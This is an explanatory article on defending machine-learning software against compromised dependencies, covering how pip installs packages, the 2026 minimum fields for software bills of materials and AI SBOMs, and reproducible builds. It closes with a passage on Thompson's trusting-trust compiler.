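# Software bills of materials and reproducible builds as defences against compromised dependencies in machine-learning software

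## How machine-learning software obtains its dependencies and where attackers enter

Programs that train or run machine-learning models consist largely of other people's code. Developers fetch that code as packages from public registries, such as the Python Package Index (PyPI) for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package that a program needs to run is called a dependency. Whoever controls a dependency can run code on the machines of people who install and use it. Attackers have repeatedly put malicious code into packages that AI developers use.

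A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with their versions, origins, hashes and relationships. If a published package has a reproducible build, outsiders can check whether it came from the source code that its publisher points to. A build is reproducible if repeating it from the same source in the same specified environment gives a byte-for-byte identical result.

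### From source code to registry

A Python package begins in a source repository, a store of source files that keeps a history of every change, usually on a service such as GitHub. The Python Packaging User Guide's *The Packaging Flow* describes the next steps. The author writes a configuration file that names a build tool, which turns one version of the source into archives. A source distribution is an archive of the source files, from which a user's machine can build the package. A wheel is a ready-to-install archive that holds only the files the user needs, and the installer just unpacks it. A pure Python package typically needs one wheel, while a package with compiled parts needs a separate wheel for each combination of Python interpreter, operating system and processor that it supports.

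The author can run the build tool on a laptop, but many projects use a build system, a service that automatically runs the build and uploads the finished archives to the registry. Nothing in these steps ensures that the wheel matches the repository, so the code a user reads on GitHub may differ from the files installed on their machine.

### One install command

Suppose a developer writes a small program that loads a language model and answers requests over the web. The program relies on transformers, a library from the AI company Hugging Face for loading and running models. The developer installs it with pip, Python's standard installer, by typing `pip install transformers`.

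pip first converts the package name to lower case, replaces each run of hyphens, underscores and full stops with a single hyphen, and requests the page for that name from the registry. The registry returns a list of files. Under the Python Packaging User Guide's *Simple repository API*, each entry gives a download address and, normally, a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if any byte does. An entry may also give the upload time and a link to a signed statement of the file's origin. The name alone selects the project, so if a developer drops a letter and somebody has registered the shorter name, pip installs that other project without warning.

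Next, pip chooses a version. The developer didn't specify one, so pip starts with the most recent, as pip's *Dependency Resolution* explains. It reads that version's list of dependencies, picks the most recent version of each, and does the same for their dependencies. When two choices are incompatible, pip goes back and tries an older version of one of them. A developer can override the preference for new releases with a cooldown, a rule that stops an installer from using releases younger than a set age. InfoQ (2026) describes a test in which the developer Simon Willison set a four-day cooldown in pip 26.1 and got an older version of his own package instead of his newer release. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, unless the developer makes an exception for them.

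For each package, pip looks for a wheel that fits the machine. If it finds none, it falls back to the source distribution, which matters for security because building it runs the package's own build code.

Installing one package can bring in many others. The packages it needs are its direct dependencies, and the packages those need in turn are its transitive dependencies. *PyPitfall* (2025), a study of 378,573 packages on PyPI, found an average of 2.6 direct and 129.6 transitive dependencies per package. The transitive average includes repeats of the same package within a dependency tree, so the number of distinct packages is lower. Most trees are shallow, but the deepest had 23 levels. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) reports a total of 305 direct and transitive dependencies for transformers. That is a development-time count, and an ordinary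 install should bring in fewer.

### When package code runs

The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* lists four ways a package can execute code on the machine: through the build, the import, and two kinds of startup file.

When pip installs a package from a source distribution, it runs the package's build code with the user's permissions, so that code can read the user's keys and files. Older projects keep their build code in a file named setup.py, and the handbook cites a 2026 count by Christopher Ariza in which 454 of the top 1,000 PyPI packages still included one. Installing from a wheel runs no build code, and users can tell pip to accept only wheels.

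Wheels do not protect against malicious code that runs on import. When a program imports a package, Python runs the package's initialization file, including any malicious code in it. The package then shares memory with the rest of the program. Gao and colleagues demonstrate the risk with a dependency that silently changes the value of pi stored in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, to 3.0. A program that later imports PyTorch gets the wrong value. They worry that an attacker could weaken a model's defences the same way, with no unusual network traffic or system calls for a security tool to notice.

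A malicious package can use Python's startup files to run code without being imported. Each time Python starts, it reads every file ending in .pth in the directory that holds installed packages. Most lines in these files add places to search for code, but Python executes any line that begins with "import", whether or not the program uses the package, according to Python's *site*, the official documentation of the startup process. Python also runs modules named sitecustomize and usercustomize if it finds them. Administrators use these modules to adjust settings, but a malicious package can supply its own.

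Python 3.15 marks executable lines in .pth files as obsolete, and version 3.18 will ignore them. This will stop existing malware that relies on these lines, but packages will still be able to run code at startup through a new type of file, ending in .start, that names a function for Python to call. Warsaw (2026), who proposed the change in *PEP 829*, acknowledges that a malicious package can use the new files too, but argues that they are easier to audit.

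### Hashes, signatures and lock files

None of the steps so far reliably checks the files for tampering. According to pip's *Secure installs* documentation, pip does nothing by default to guard against remote tampering. It does compare each download with the hash on the registry's page, which catches corrupted transfers. But the hash comes from the same place as the file, so an attacker who could replace one could replace the other.

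Unlike a hash, a digital signature carries information about who made a file. The signer computes it from the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. On PyPI, signatures are mainly provenance attestations, which are signed statements of which source, commit and build system produced a package. By the end of 2025, 17% of uploads included an attestation, according to bernat.tech's *Defense in Depth*, a guide by a maintainer of several Python packaging tools. The guide warns that attestations establish where code came from, not whether it is safe. An attacker who can alter a project's publishing workflow can use it to publish malicious packages with the project's genuine signature.

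The check against swapped files depends on the user keeping their own copy of the hashes. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every dependency to be installed. In hash-checking mode, pip computes the hash of each file it downloads and stops if the result is not on the list. This mode requires an exact version and a hash for every package, including transitive dependencies, because a single unhashed entry would be enough to let an attacker in. If pip encounters a package that the file omits, it reports an error. One package may have several hashes because its wheels differ between platforms.

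Lock files are long, and tools generate them. Willison's lock file for two applications and their dependencies had 519 lines. It used the standard pylock.toml format, and pip 26.1 has experimental support for installing from such files.

Many developers list only exact versions, without hashes, as `pip freeze` does. This is weaker, though perhaps less so than it sounds. It relies on the registry not to change a file under an existing version number, and PyPI does block that, as pip's documentation points out. However, PyPI long allowed publishers to add new files to an old release. An attacker with a publisher's account could add a wheel for a platform that had none, and users on that platform would get it even if they had pinned a version from years before. In July 2026, PyPI narrowed this gap by rejecting new files more than 14 days after a release (*Releases now reject new files after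 14 days*, 2026). Few projects had a use for the old behaviour, as only 56 of the top 15,000 packages had added a wheel for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after the release. Hashes cover the remaining two weeks, because a file added after the developer made the lock file will not match any hash in it.

A lock file with hashes makes every install use the same bytes. If those bytes were malicious when the developer first locked them, later installs will use the same malicious files for as long as a registry or cache still supplies them. Each update of the lock file repeats the risk, because the developer again accepts new files on trust. A wheel's hash also provides no evidence about the source code the wheel was built from.

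### The entry points

Malicious code can get into those first bytes at several stages. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, in *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, mark eight threats on a diagram of the open-source supply chain, from an unauthorised change in the source to the use of a compromised package. For a Python or npm package they come down to five places, in the order in which code travels:

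1. The source repository: an attacker gets malicious code into the project's own source.
2. The build system: an attacker changes what happens between the source and the finished package.
3. The publisher's credentials: an attacker steals a password or upload key and publishes under the project's name.
4. The registry: an attacker interferes with the service that stores and delivers packages.
5. The name the user types: an attacker registers a name that a person or an installer will take for another.

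The last of these includes typosquatting, where the malicious package has a name easily mistaken for a legitimate package's, and dependency confusion, where the installer fetches a public package instead of a private one with the same name.

Meiklejohn and colleagues also mark using a compromised dependency as a threat. The list does not include it separately because the attacker must still have entered that dependency by one of the five routes, one level further down the tree. Attacks often combine routes. The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a tool that gives programs a common interface to many AI models, began with a compromised security scanner in the project's automated workflow, which exposed the key for uploading to PyPI.

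### Why attackers target AI developers

The most direct reason to attack machine-learning developers is that their machines usually hold keys for cloud computing and paid model services, which are worth money at once. Criminals use such accounts to run AI services at the victim's expense. After a second compromise of LiteLLM, in October 2026, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins within about four and a half hours of uploading the malicious release, to see which AI models the accounts could reach (Martin, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, 2026). In November, attackers took over Microsoft's agent-framework package and released two malicious versions in roughly half an hour (Fadilpašić, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, 2026). The security company Socket found that both versions used .pth files to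 steal credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for automated build systems (*Microsoft’s agent-framework PyPI package Compromised with Credential Stealer*, 2026).

An attacker who steals a build credential for PyPI or GitHub can also use it to compromise another project, steal more credentials from that project's users and repeat the process. PyPI's *Incident Report* on the March attacks describes this cycle and contrasts it with most malware on the registry, which arrives as new packages that nobody yet depends on.

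AI software also gives attackers more places to start. The transformers package has 305 dependencies, while Gao and colleagues count 14 for requests, a basic library for web communication. They also compared packages from popular machine-learning and Linux projects, and none of the Linux packages had more than 150 dependencies.

Many installs also fetch whatever version of a package is newest. LiteLLM normally sees 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious March releases in the two hours and 32 minutes they were available. PyPI's staff estimate from this that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installs set no fixed version and fetched the latest one. The estimate assumes that installs ran at their average rate during the attack, but even as a rough figure it means that many systems were not using a lock file, and one from the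 day before would have kept the malicious versions out.

It is less clear that AI developers are more careless than others. Gao and colleagues compared security discussions in 50 popular machine-learning projects on GitHub with those in 50 popular projects of other kinds, using a language model to help sort them. Discussion of supply-chain security was sparse in both groups and similar in content. The study measured what contributors wrote about rather than what they did, but it suggests that machine-learning projects take about as much care as other projects while having many more dependencies.

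## What a software bill of materials contains

An SBOM describes finished software to people who may not have helped build it, whereas a lock file controls what an installer fetches. Both can record exact versions and hashes, but a hospital that buys a diagnostic program never sees the vendor's lock file. It can ask the vendor for an SBOM, keep it, and search it for any package later found to contain malicious code.

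The current international baseline for these lists is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 29 July 2026 with 17 partner agencies, most of them from other countries. It replaces *The Minimum Elements for an SBOM*, which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) issued in 2021. Neither version creates a legal duty.

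### The 17 data fields

The first nine fields below describe the SBOM document. The other eight describe the software it covers and each component in that software.

| Field | What it records | In the 2021 minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM author | Who made the SBOM | Yes |
| SBOM author signature | The author's digital signature on the SBOM | No |
| SBOM data format name | The file format | No |
| SBOM data format version | The version of that format | No |
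| SBOM generation context | The stage at which the author made the SBOM, and the data available then | No |
| SBOM timestamp | When the author last changed the data | Yes |
| SBOM tool name | The program that generated the SBOM | No |
| SBOM tool version | The version of that program | No |
| SBOM version | Which revision of the SBOM this is | No |
| Component producer | Who created the component | Yes, as "supplier name" |
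| Component name | The producer's name for it | Yes |
| Component version | The producer's version number | Yes |
| Component identifiers | Keys for finding the component in databases | Yes |
| Component dependency relationship | Which component needs which | Yes |
| Component hash value | A hash of the component's executable file | No |
| Component hash algorithm | The method that produced the hash | No |
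| Component license | The terms of use | No |

An author who cannot or will not fill in a field should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. Otherwise a reader cannot tell a component with no dependencies from one whose dependencies nobody looked up.

### Fields that help to detect tampering

A tampered copy of a package can keep the name, version and producer of the genuine one, but not its hash. CISA also asks for the hash algorithm, because the common algorithms SHA-256 and SHA-512 produce different hashes for the same file. Some authors cannot supply a hash. NTIA gives the example of a tool that detects a component by analysing a compiled program and never handles the original file. Under the 2026 guidance, the author should then mark the hash as unknown.

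The hash field covers executable files, and an SBOM may leave out files that are not code, including configuration files that matter for security. This distinction does not suit Python well, because a .pth file looks like configuration but can run code. A wheel's hash covers any .pth file inside the wheel, but a .pth file that another program later writes into the package directory belongs to no listed component.

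Identifiers let a tool match an entry with a database without guessing from names. A common type is the package URL, which combines the registry, package name and version. For example, `pkg:pypi/wordsplit@1.0.3` means version 1.0.3 of a PyPI package called wordsplit. A package URL does not identify the package's exact contents, and every wheel of that version can share it. A company's private package may also have the same package URL as an unrelated public one, unless the URL includes the private registry's address. CISA therefore also allows identifiers computed from the content, such as the Software Hash Identifier.

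The dependency relationship shows how a component got into the software. If a developer copies code from another project instead of installing it, CISA treats the copy as a dependency too, and suggests that the author list it as though it were a separate version of the original.

The generation context matters because the same program can have different contents at different stages. An SBOM made before the build may be based only on the project's source files, which often specify a range such as "version 1.0 or later" for a package. The installer later selects a specific version, which an SBOM made during or after the build can record.

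The author's signature makes later changes to the list detectable, but an author can sign a list that is wrong or incomplete. The signature also does not show how the listed packages were built, which provenance attestations record.

### What changed from 2021

NTIA's 2021 minimum for a software bill of materials had seven fields. None of them distinguished an altered package from the original, so the minimum was of little use against tampering. NTIA recommended also including a hash and the lifecycle stage but did not require either. CISA has now added both to the minimum.

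The other large change concerns depth. NTIA required only top-level dependencies, with enough detail for a reader to look up the rest. CISA asks for all components, including transitive dependencies, although an author may link to a separate SBOM for a component if the recipient can open it. Packages on PyPI have far more transitive than direct dependencies, so an SBOM that met only the 2021 minimum could omit most of a program's packages.

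CISA also withdrew NTIA's request that recipients tolerate occasional errors made in good faith. It argues that the tools have improved so much that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate", and it lets organisations count errors against a supplier. This is optimistic, because generators still miss and misidentify components. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out that the guidance also contains no test that would catch these errors. CISA leaves accuracy and completeness outside the minimum elements and suggests that recipients look for unlisted components with other tools, such as programs that analyse compiled code.

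### The SPDX and CycloneDX formats

The minimum elements do not prescribe a file format. Most software bills of materials use one of two: System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), from the Linux Foundation, or CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format that tools can process. NTIA's list also included Software Identification tags, which CISA has dropped for lack of use.

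*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes the core capabilities of SPDX and CycloneDX as comparable. Organisations often prefer SPDX for checking licences and tracking origins, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and automating security checks. SPDX became an international standard in 2021, and ISO's draft *Information technology — SPDX® Specification V3.0* will replace that edition. The current CycloneDX standard is version 1.7, which the standards body Ecma International adopted as *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025).

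CycloneDX can also record how a tool identified a component and with what level of confidence. In the sample file in CycloneDX's *Software Components*, a matching file name has a confidence of 0.1 and a matching hash 0.7. These numbers are only illustrative, but the feature helps readers distinguish components identified by a file's contents from those identified by its name.

### A worked example

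Take an invented service called answers, which runs a language model and replies to requests over the web. It uses two packages directly, modelload and webserve, and modelload needs a third, wordsplit. Part of a CycloneDX file for release 3.0 could look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-11-02T09:00:00Z",
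    "lifecycles": [ { "phase": "build" } ],
    "component": {
      "type": "application", "bom-ref": "answers",
      "name": "answers", "version": "3.0"
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "library", "bom-ref": "modelload",
      "name": "modelload", "version": "2.4.1",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/modelload@2.4.1",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9c41...e07b" } ]
    },
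    {
      "type": "library", "bom-ref": "webserve",
      "name": "webserve", "version": "5.2.0",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/webserve@5.2.0",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "27da...41f6" } ]
    },
    {
      "type": "library", "bom-ref": "wordsplit",
      "name": "wordsplit", "version": "1.0.3",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/wordsplit@1.0.3",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e83b...5a10" } ]
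    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "answers", "dependsOn": [ "modelload", "webserve" ] },
    { "ref": "modelload", "dependsOn": [ "wordsplit" ] },
    { "ref": "webserve", "dependsOn": [] },
    { "ref": "wordsplit", "dependsOn": [] }
  ]
}
```

The metadata block identifies the service and records that the author made the SBOM during the build. Each `bom-ref` is a unique label within the file, which the dependencies block uses to connect components. The second line of the dependencies block makes wordsplit a transitive dependency of the service. The empty lists mean that webserve and wordsplit have no dependencies of their own. To meet the 2026 minimum, the author would have to add the missing fields, including the author's name and signature, the tool, and each component's producer and licence. CycloneDX also lets the author declare whether the whole inventory is complete, incomplete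 or of unknown completeness.

#### Finding systems that contain a bad version

Suppose a security advisory, a public notice that a particular version of some software has a security problem, reports malicious code in wordsplit 1.0.3. Formats such as the Common Security Advisory Framework let tools read advisories automatically. A company that keeps SBOMs for all its systems can search them for `pkg:pypi/wordsplit@1.0.3`. The search returns the SBOM for answers 3.0, and its dependencies block shows that the package came in through modelload. The developers may never have heard of wordsplit, so this saves them from having to trace it themselves.

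The search only works once somebody has discovered the bad version and published its name, so it speeds up the response to an attack but does not detect one. It also requires every system to have an SBOM that matches what is running. If the installer fetched newer versions when the company deployed the service, an SBOM from the earlier build can list the wrong versions.

Old SBOMs are worth keeping too. If a system installed one of the malicious LiteLLM releases in March 2026 and updated the next day, its current SBOM would not list that release, but the attacker might already have the system's keys. To find out which keys to replace, the operator needs a record of what the system contained on the day of the attack.

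CISA also wants recipients to be able to conclude that a problem does not affect them if the SBOM does not list the affected component. That conclusion requires a complete list, whereas one correct entry is enough to show that a system contains wordsplit.

A product can also contain a flawed component and still be safe. Suppose wordsplit has an accidental flaw that makes it crash when reading a certain kind of compressed file, but answers never gives it those files. The vendor can publish a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, a machine-readable notice of whether a known vulnerability affects a particular product. If the notice says "not affected", customers don't need to update urgently. Customers currently have to trust the vendor's claim in most cases. CycloneDX has announced version 2.0, due in autumn 2026, which lets a VEX statement include the analysis behind it and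 lets an independent party record its disagreement in the same file.

VEX suits accidental flaws better than malicious packages. A vendor can often argue that its product never calls the flawed function. This argument does not hold for malicious code that runs when Python imports the package, or even when Python starts.

#### Comparing a recorded hash with the installed file

The company can also check whether its copy of wordsplit has changed since the author made the SBOM. It computes the SHA-256 hash of its copy and compares the result with `e83b...5a10`. A mismatch reveals a change even if nobody has reported an attack.

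In Python the check takes an extra step, because pip unpacks wheels during installation. If the SBOM records the wheel's hash, no installed file will match it. The company has to keep the original wheel or download it again, and check that against the SBOM. It can then compare the installed files with RECORD, a file in every wheel that lists hashes of the other files. It should use the copy of RECORD inside the verified wheel, since an attacker who can alter the installed files can also alter the installed RECORD. Some differences will be harmless, such as compiled files that Python creates after installation.

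A match is meaningful only if the recorded hash came from a good copy and an attacker could not have edited the SBOM. The author's signature helps protect against edits, but it cannot establish that the copy was good. If wordsplit 1.0.3 was already malicious when the build fetched it, the check still passes, as it would with a lock file. NTIA therefore describes the comparison as one against a "known, trusted version".

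#### Comparing two releases

The company could spot some attacks before anyone reports them by comparing the SBOMs of successive releases. Suppose the SBOM for answers 3.1 lists webserve 5.2.1 in place of 5.2.0, along with a fourth component, fastlog 0.1.0, which webserve now needs. A reviewer may wonder why such a small update to a web server adds a new logging package, and hold the release until someone has looked at the package. SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) lists a tool for reviewing such changes, SBOMlyze, which reads both main formats.

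The reviewer needs a reliable earlier SBOM and some idea of which changes the developers intended. The two SBOMs should also be generated at the same stage and with the same tool, or the differences between them may reflect how they were generated rather than changes in the software. The reviewer can check this using the new fields for the tool and the generation context.

A fourth component is easy to notice in a small service. But an ordinary update to a real AI application with hundreds of dependencies may change dozens of them, and a reviewer who sees that many changes every week will probably stop investigating each one. The comparison is also weak against a compromised release of a package that the service already uses. Malicious code hidden in webserve 5.2.1 would change only a version number and a hash, as a genuine update does. Even when the comparison reveals a malicious package,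 the build machine may already have run it, so the company would still have to check whether that machine's keys are safe.

### Adding models and datasets

The example omits something that matters a great deal to an AI service. The modelload package loads a file of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and the SBOM lists neither that file nor the data behind it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group addressed this in *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, published in May 2026. An SBOM for AI extends an ordinary SBOM with entries for models, datasets and other parts specific to AI systems. Because AI systems are also software, the group's elements come on top of the ordinary minimum. There are 50 of them, in seven clusters:

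| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM itself, including its author, tool and signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The system's parts, the data flows between them and the intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, hash, origins, training and licence |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset's content, hash, origins and sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, and a link to a list of hardware |
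| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating measures such as uptime |

The model hash identifies a weights file, as the component hash identifies a Python wheel. If a vendor that sells a model's answers records this hash, a customer can tell whether someone has since replaced the weights. Like the component hash, the model hash gives no evidence of how the file was produced.

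Lineage records which earlier model a developer started from, for instance when fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose). If a base model were found to be compromised, a company could use this information to search for every system built on a descendant of it, as it would search for wordsplit after an advisory. But the working group put lineage in the model description, along with the model's capabilities and known limitations, instead of giving it a separate element, so authors may well write it as free text that tools cannot search reliably.

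The dataset elements include a hash of the dataset file and a record of where the data came from, who collected it and how they processed and labelled it. Another element lists the software used to create or maintain the dataset and should show whether the dataset derives from another. A team that learned of a compromised labelling tool could use this list to find the training data the tool was used on.

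Both formats can already record much of this information. CycloneDX has supported AI systems since version 1.5, released in June 2023. SPDX added profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, released in April 2024. A working group of more than 90 people spent over two years on the SPDX profiles, and Rajbahadur and colleagues report that it considered 103 candidate fields and kept 36. The group made only five fields compulsory for a model and six for a dataset, because it prioritised wide adoption over completeness. In October 2026 SPDX announced Pitloom, a tool that generates SBOMs for Python applications and AI models from a project's build configuration and model files in common formats.

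The G7 guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis expects its elements to appear in contracts and customers' security questionnaires (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). The working group warns that an SBOM for AI is not enough alone to secure a supply chain, and that organisations need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

### What the law requires

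The broadest legal duty comes from the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in the technical documentation for products with digital elements, meaning most hardware and software sold in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, duties to report security problems began on 11 September 2026, and the act applies in full from 11 December 2027. noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the SBOM duty starts on the later date, so it is not yet in force.

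Manufacturers have reason to start earlier, because they already have to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A company without an inventory may struggle to identify the affected products in that time. Digital Watch's *ENISA finds Cyber Resilience Act driving SBOM adoption across industries* reports that in a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the end of 2025, 78% of respondents had begun to introduce SBOMs, though 44% were still at a pilot or limited stage.

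The act sets a lower minimum than CISA does. It requires an SBOM to cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, so a manufacturer could comply with an SBOM for answers that lists modelload and webserve but leaves out wordsplit.

The United States loosened its federal purchasing rules in 2026. Earlier memoranda from the White House budget office had directed agencies to collect suppliers' statements about secure development and, where appropriate, SBOMs. The office's director withdrew those memoranda on 23 January. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, calls the earlier processes "unproven and burdensome" and objects that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may, but need not, use contract terms that require a supplier to provide a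 current SBOM on request. For cloud platforms, those terms should specify an SBOM of the running environment.

Some sectors have stricter rules. Since March 2023, companies seeking US approval for medical devices with cybersecurity risks have had to submit an SBOM covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. Morgan Lewis notes that regulators may refuse an application if its SBOM is deficient. The rule applies to AI products that are such devices or form part of one. For most other AI software sold in the United States, whether a customer gets an SBOM depends on the contract.

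## What a reproducible build proves

To check whether a wheel came from the source code its publisher points to, somebody has to repeat the build and see whether they get the same file. Neither an SBOM nor a lock file shows this.

### The guarantee and the test

The usual definition of a reproducible build, in the Reproducible Builds project's *Definitions*, fixes the source, the build environment and the build instructions. The environment includes the build's dependencies and their versions, its settings, and any system variables that the tools read. Whoever claims that a build is reproducible decides which details of the environment matter.

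Pohl, Novák and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that reproducibility is a property of the source, instructions, environment and results together. The same repository may build reproducibly in one environment and not in another. Developers can't test every set of conditions, so they usually repeat a build while changing things like the system clock and the build folder. If the output stays the same, they treat the build as reproducible.

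Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, write the guarantee as an implication:

```
source1 = source2   ⇒   build1(source1) = build2(source2)
```

If a build is reproducible, two runs from the same source in the specified environment produce identical packages. Usually, different people do the two runs on different machines. Comparing the packages is therefore a security test. If they differ even though the sources were the same, at least one run did not follow the specification, or somebody changed its output afterwards. If the second run was an honest independent rebuild, the problem lies with the published package.

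Suppose malware on the publisher's machine adds a line to the invented package wordsplit during the build, and the line steals cloud keys. The repository stays clean, so a rebuilder who starts from the same commit on another machine gets a wheel without the line, and the two hashes differ. The hashes would also differ if the build was clean but an attacker with a stolen password uploaded another wheel in its place. *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems*, by Benedetti, Solarin and colleagues, describes a real case of the second kind. In 2018 an attacker took over the account behind the PyPI package ssh-decorate and uploaded a version that sent users' login credentials to a remote server. An independent build would have produced a different hash from that of the uploaded version.

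If the hashes match, the published package is exactly what the source produces in that environment. Even if the publisher's machine was infected, the infection did not alter the package. Anyone who has reviewed the source has, in effect, reviewed the package too.

Unlike searching SBOMs, rebuilding a package and comparing it with the published copy can reveal an attack that nobody has reported. But it protects only users who wait for the result. If a rebuilder needs a day and a developer installs the package within the hour, the result comes too late to prevent an attack and can only help the developer work out which keys to replace.

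### What the test assumes

The rebuilder needs the right source, which registries make hard to find. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes reproducible builds from verifiable packages. A package is verifiable if an outsider with only the published file can recover the inputs and repeat the build. The Linux distribution Debian builds packages on its own machines and can keep a record of the inputs. PyPI and npm receive finished archives, so they have no authoritative record of how anyone made them.

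Neither a wheel nor a source distribution records which source it was built from, according to *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, a snarky.ca post by a 2026 nominee for the Python Packaging Council. A rebuilder often has to guess from a version tag, which the project can move or delete after the release.

The build tools need a record as well. A wheel can contain an SBOM that lists the tools used to build it. snarky.ca suggests that build tools should write this list themselves, so that publishers would have no extra work. People could also search the lists for a build tool that later turns out to be compromised, even if nobody repeats the build. Source distributions have no comparable place for an SBOM.

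The test also assumes that the rebuilder is honest and the build tools are uncompromised. A rebuilder could report a match without having built anything. A compromised compiler could add the same malicious code on both the publisher's machine and the rebuilder's, so the builds would still match.

Rebuilding from the wrong commit or with the wrong tool version normally produces a false alarm, which might take somebody an afternoon to investigate. A dishonest rebuilder or a compromised tool can cause a false match, which is much worse because nobody investigates a match.

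Solarin and colleagues rebuild packages with each registry's standard packaging command instead of the publisher's own release workflow, because an attacker may have changed that workflow. As a result, legitimate extra steps in a workflow, such as generating a file, also show up as differences between the rebuilt and published packages.

### Harmless differences and their remedies

Two honest builds of the same source often differ. The common causes are well known:

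| Cause | How it changes the package | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Build time | Archives and generated files record the current time | Use a fixed build date |
| File order | The operating system may list files in any order | Sort the files before packing |
| Names and paths | Tools write file names or folders into their output | Use the same paths, or strip them |
| File permissions | The archive records permissions that depend on the user's settings | Write fixed permissions |
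| Tool versions | A newer tool generates different code or metadata | Record and install the exact versions |
| Randomness and parallel work | Items appear in a different order or with different labels | Fix the random seed and the order |

Small details can make two builds differ. research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) describes two compiled programs that differed in six bytes only because one source file was called ccevil.c and the other cc.c, and the compiler had put the file name into the program. Tool versions can have larger effects. Solarin and colleagues found that the publisher of tidesurf 0.2.1 had built it with version 3.2.3 of Cython, a tool that translates Python-like code into C. The project had not fixed the Cython version, so during their rebuild the installer fetched version 3.2.6, as it would for an ordinary dependency. The newer version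 generated different C files.

*Kettle* (2026), a paper on an alternative to rebuilding, objects that one non-reproducible component anywhere in the chain breaks the byte-for-byte guarantee. A large program may therefore fail the test because a single tool's output varies between runs.

Developers can make a build reproducible by controlling its inputs and tools, or by overwriting the parts of the output that are known to vary. Pohl and colleagues describe the first approach as more general but demanding, since every input has to stay available and every tool has to be deterministic. The second approach requires a close understanding of the file format and cannot repair differences caused by using another version of a dependency.

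The standard remedy for varying build timestamps is a fixed build date. Reproducible Builds (2015) specifies a variable called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which holds the date as a number of seconds since the start of 1970. Its value must depend only on the source, and a developer can use the date of the latest commit. Build tools must write this date wherever they would have written the current time. They may keep older timestamps from the source, but they replace any later ones with the fixed date. This loses little useful information, because old software can be rebuilt at any time, so the build time is a poor guide to the software's age.

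#### A timestamp that changes a hash

A wheel is a zip archive, which stores a modification time for each file. Suppose wordsplit 1.0.3 contains four files: one Python file and the metadata files METADATA, WHEEL and RECORD. The publisher's build tool stamps all four with the current time, 09:00:00. A rebuilder uses the same source, tools and settings on the same day, but starts at 09:00:02.

The zip format stores the time of day in two bytes. In hexadecimal, 09:00:00 becomes `00 48` and 09:00:02 becomes `01 48`. The archive stores each file's time twice, once beside the file and once in an index at the end, so eight bytes of the wheel change, which changes the hash completely. If the published wheel's hash is `e83b...5a10`, the rebuilt wheel's might be `71fc...20d9`.

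Unpacking the two wheels would produce the same four files. Even RECORD would match, because its hashes don't cover timestamps. The wheels would install the same code, but comparing the wheels' own hashes can't distinguish this case from the one with the stolen cloud keys.

If both builders set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` to 1790845200, which is 09:00:00 UTC on 1 October 2026, a tool that supports the variable writes the same time into both archives. The hashes then match if nothing else differs. Benedetti and colleagues found that file permissions were another large cause of differences between Python wheels, and that setting the variable has no effect on them. The build tools flit and hatch already write fixed archive metadata. For other tools, the researchers wrote patches that set the permissions too.

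Anyone rebuilding the software later also has to find out which date the publisher used. Solarin and colleagues read it from the published archive if all the files have the same timestamp, and otherwise try the commit date.

### Thompson's compiler

The assumption that the build tools are uncompromised is the hardest to check. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and many compilers are written in the language they compile. Each new version of such a compiler therefore needs an older one to translate it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how to hide an attack in this chain of compilers.

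Thompson first changed the C compiler to recognise the source code of the Unix login program and, when compiling it, add code that accepted a secret password as well as the real one. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so Thompson added a second change that made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes. After compiling this version once and installing the result, Thompson could remove both changes from the source. The installed compiler would still insert them whenever it compiled the clean source.

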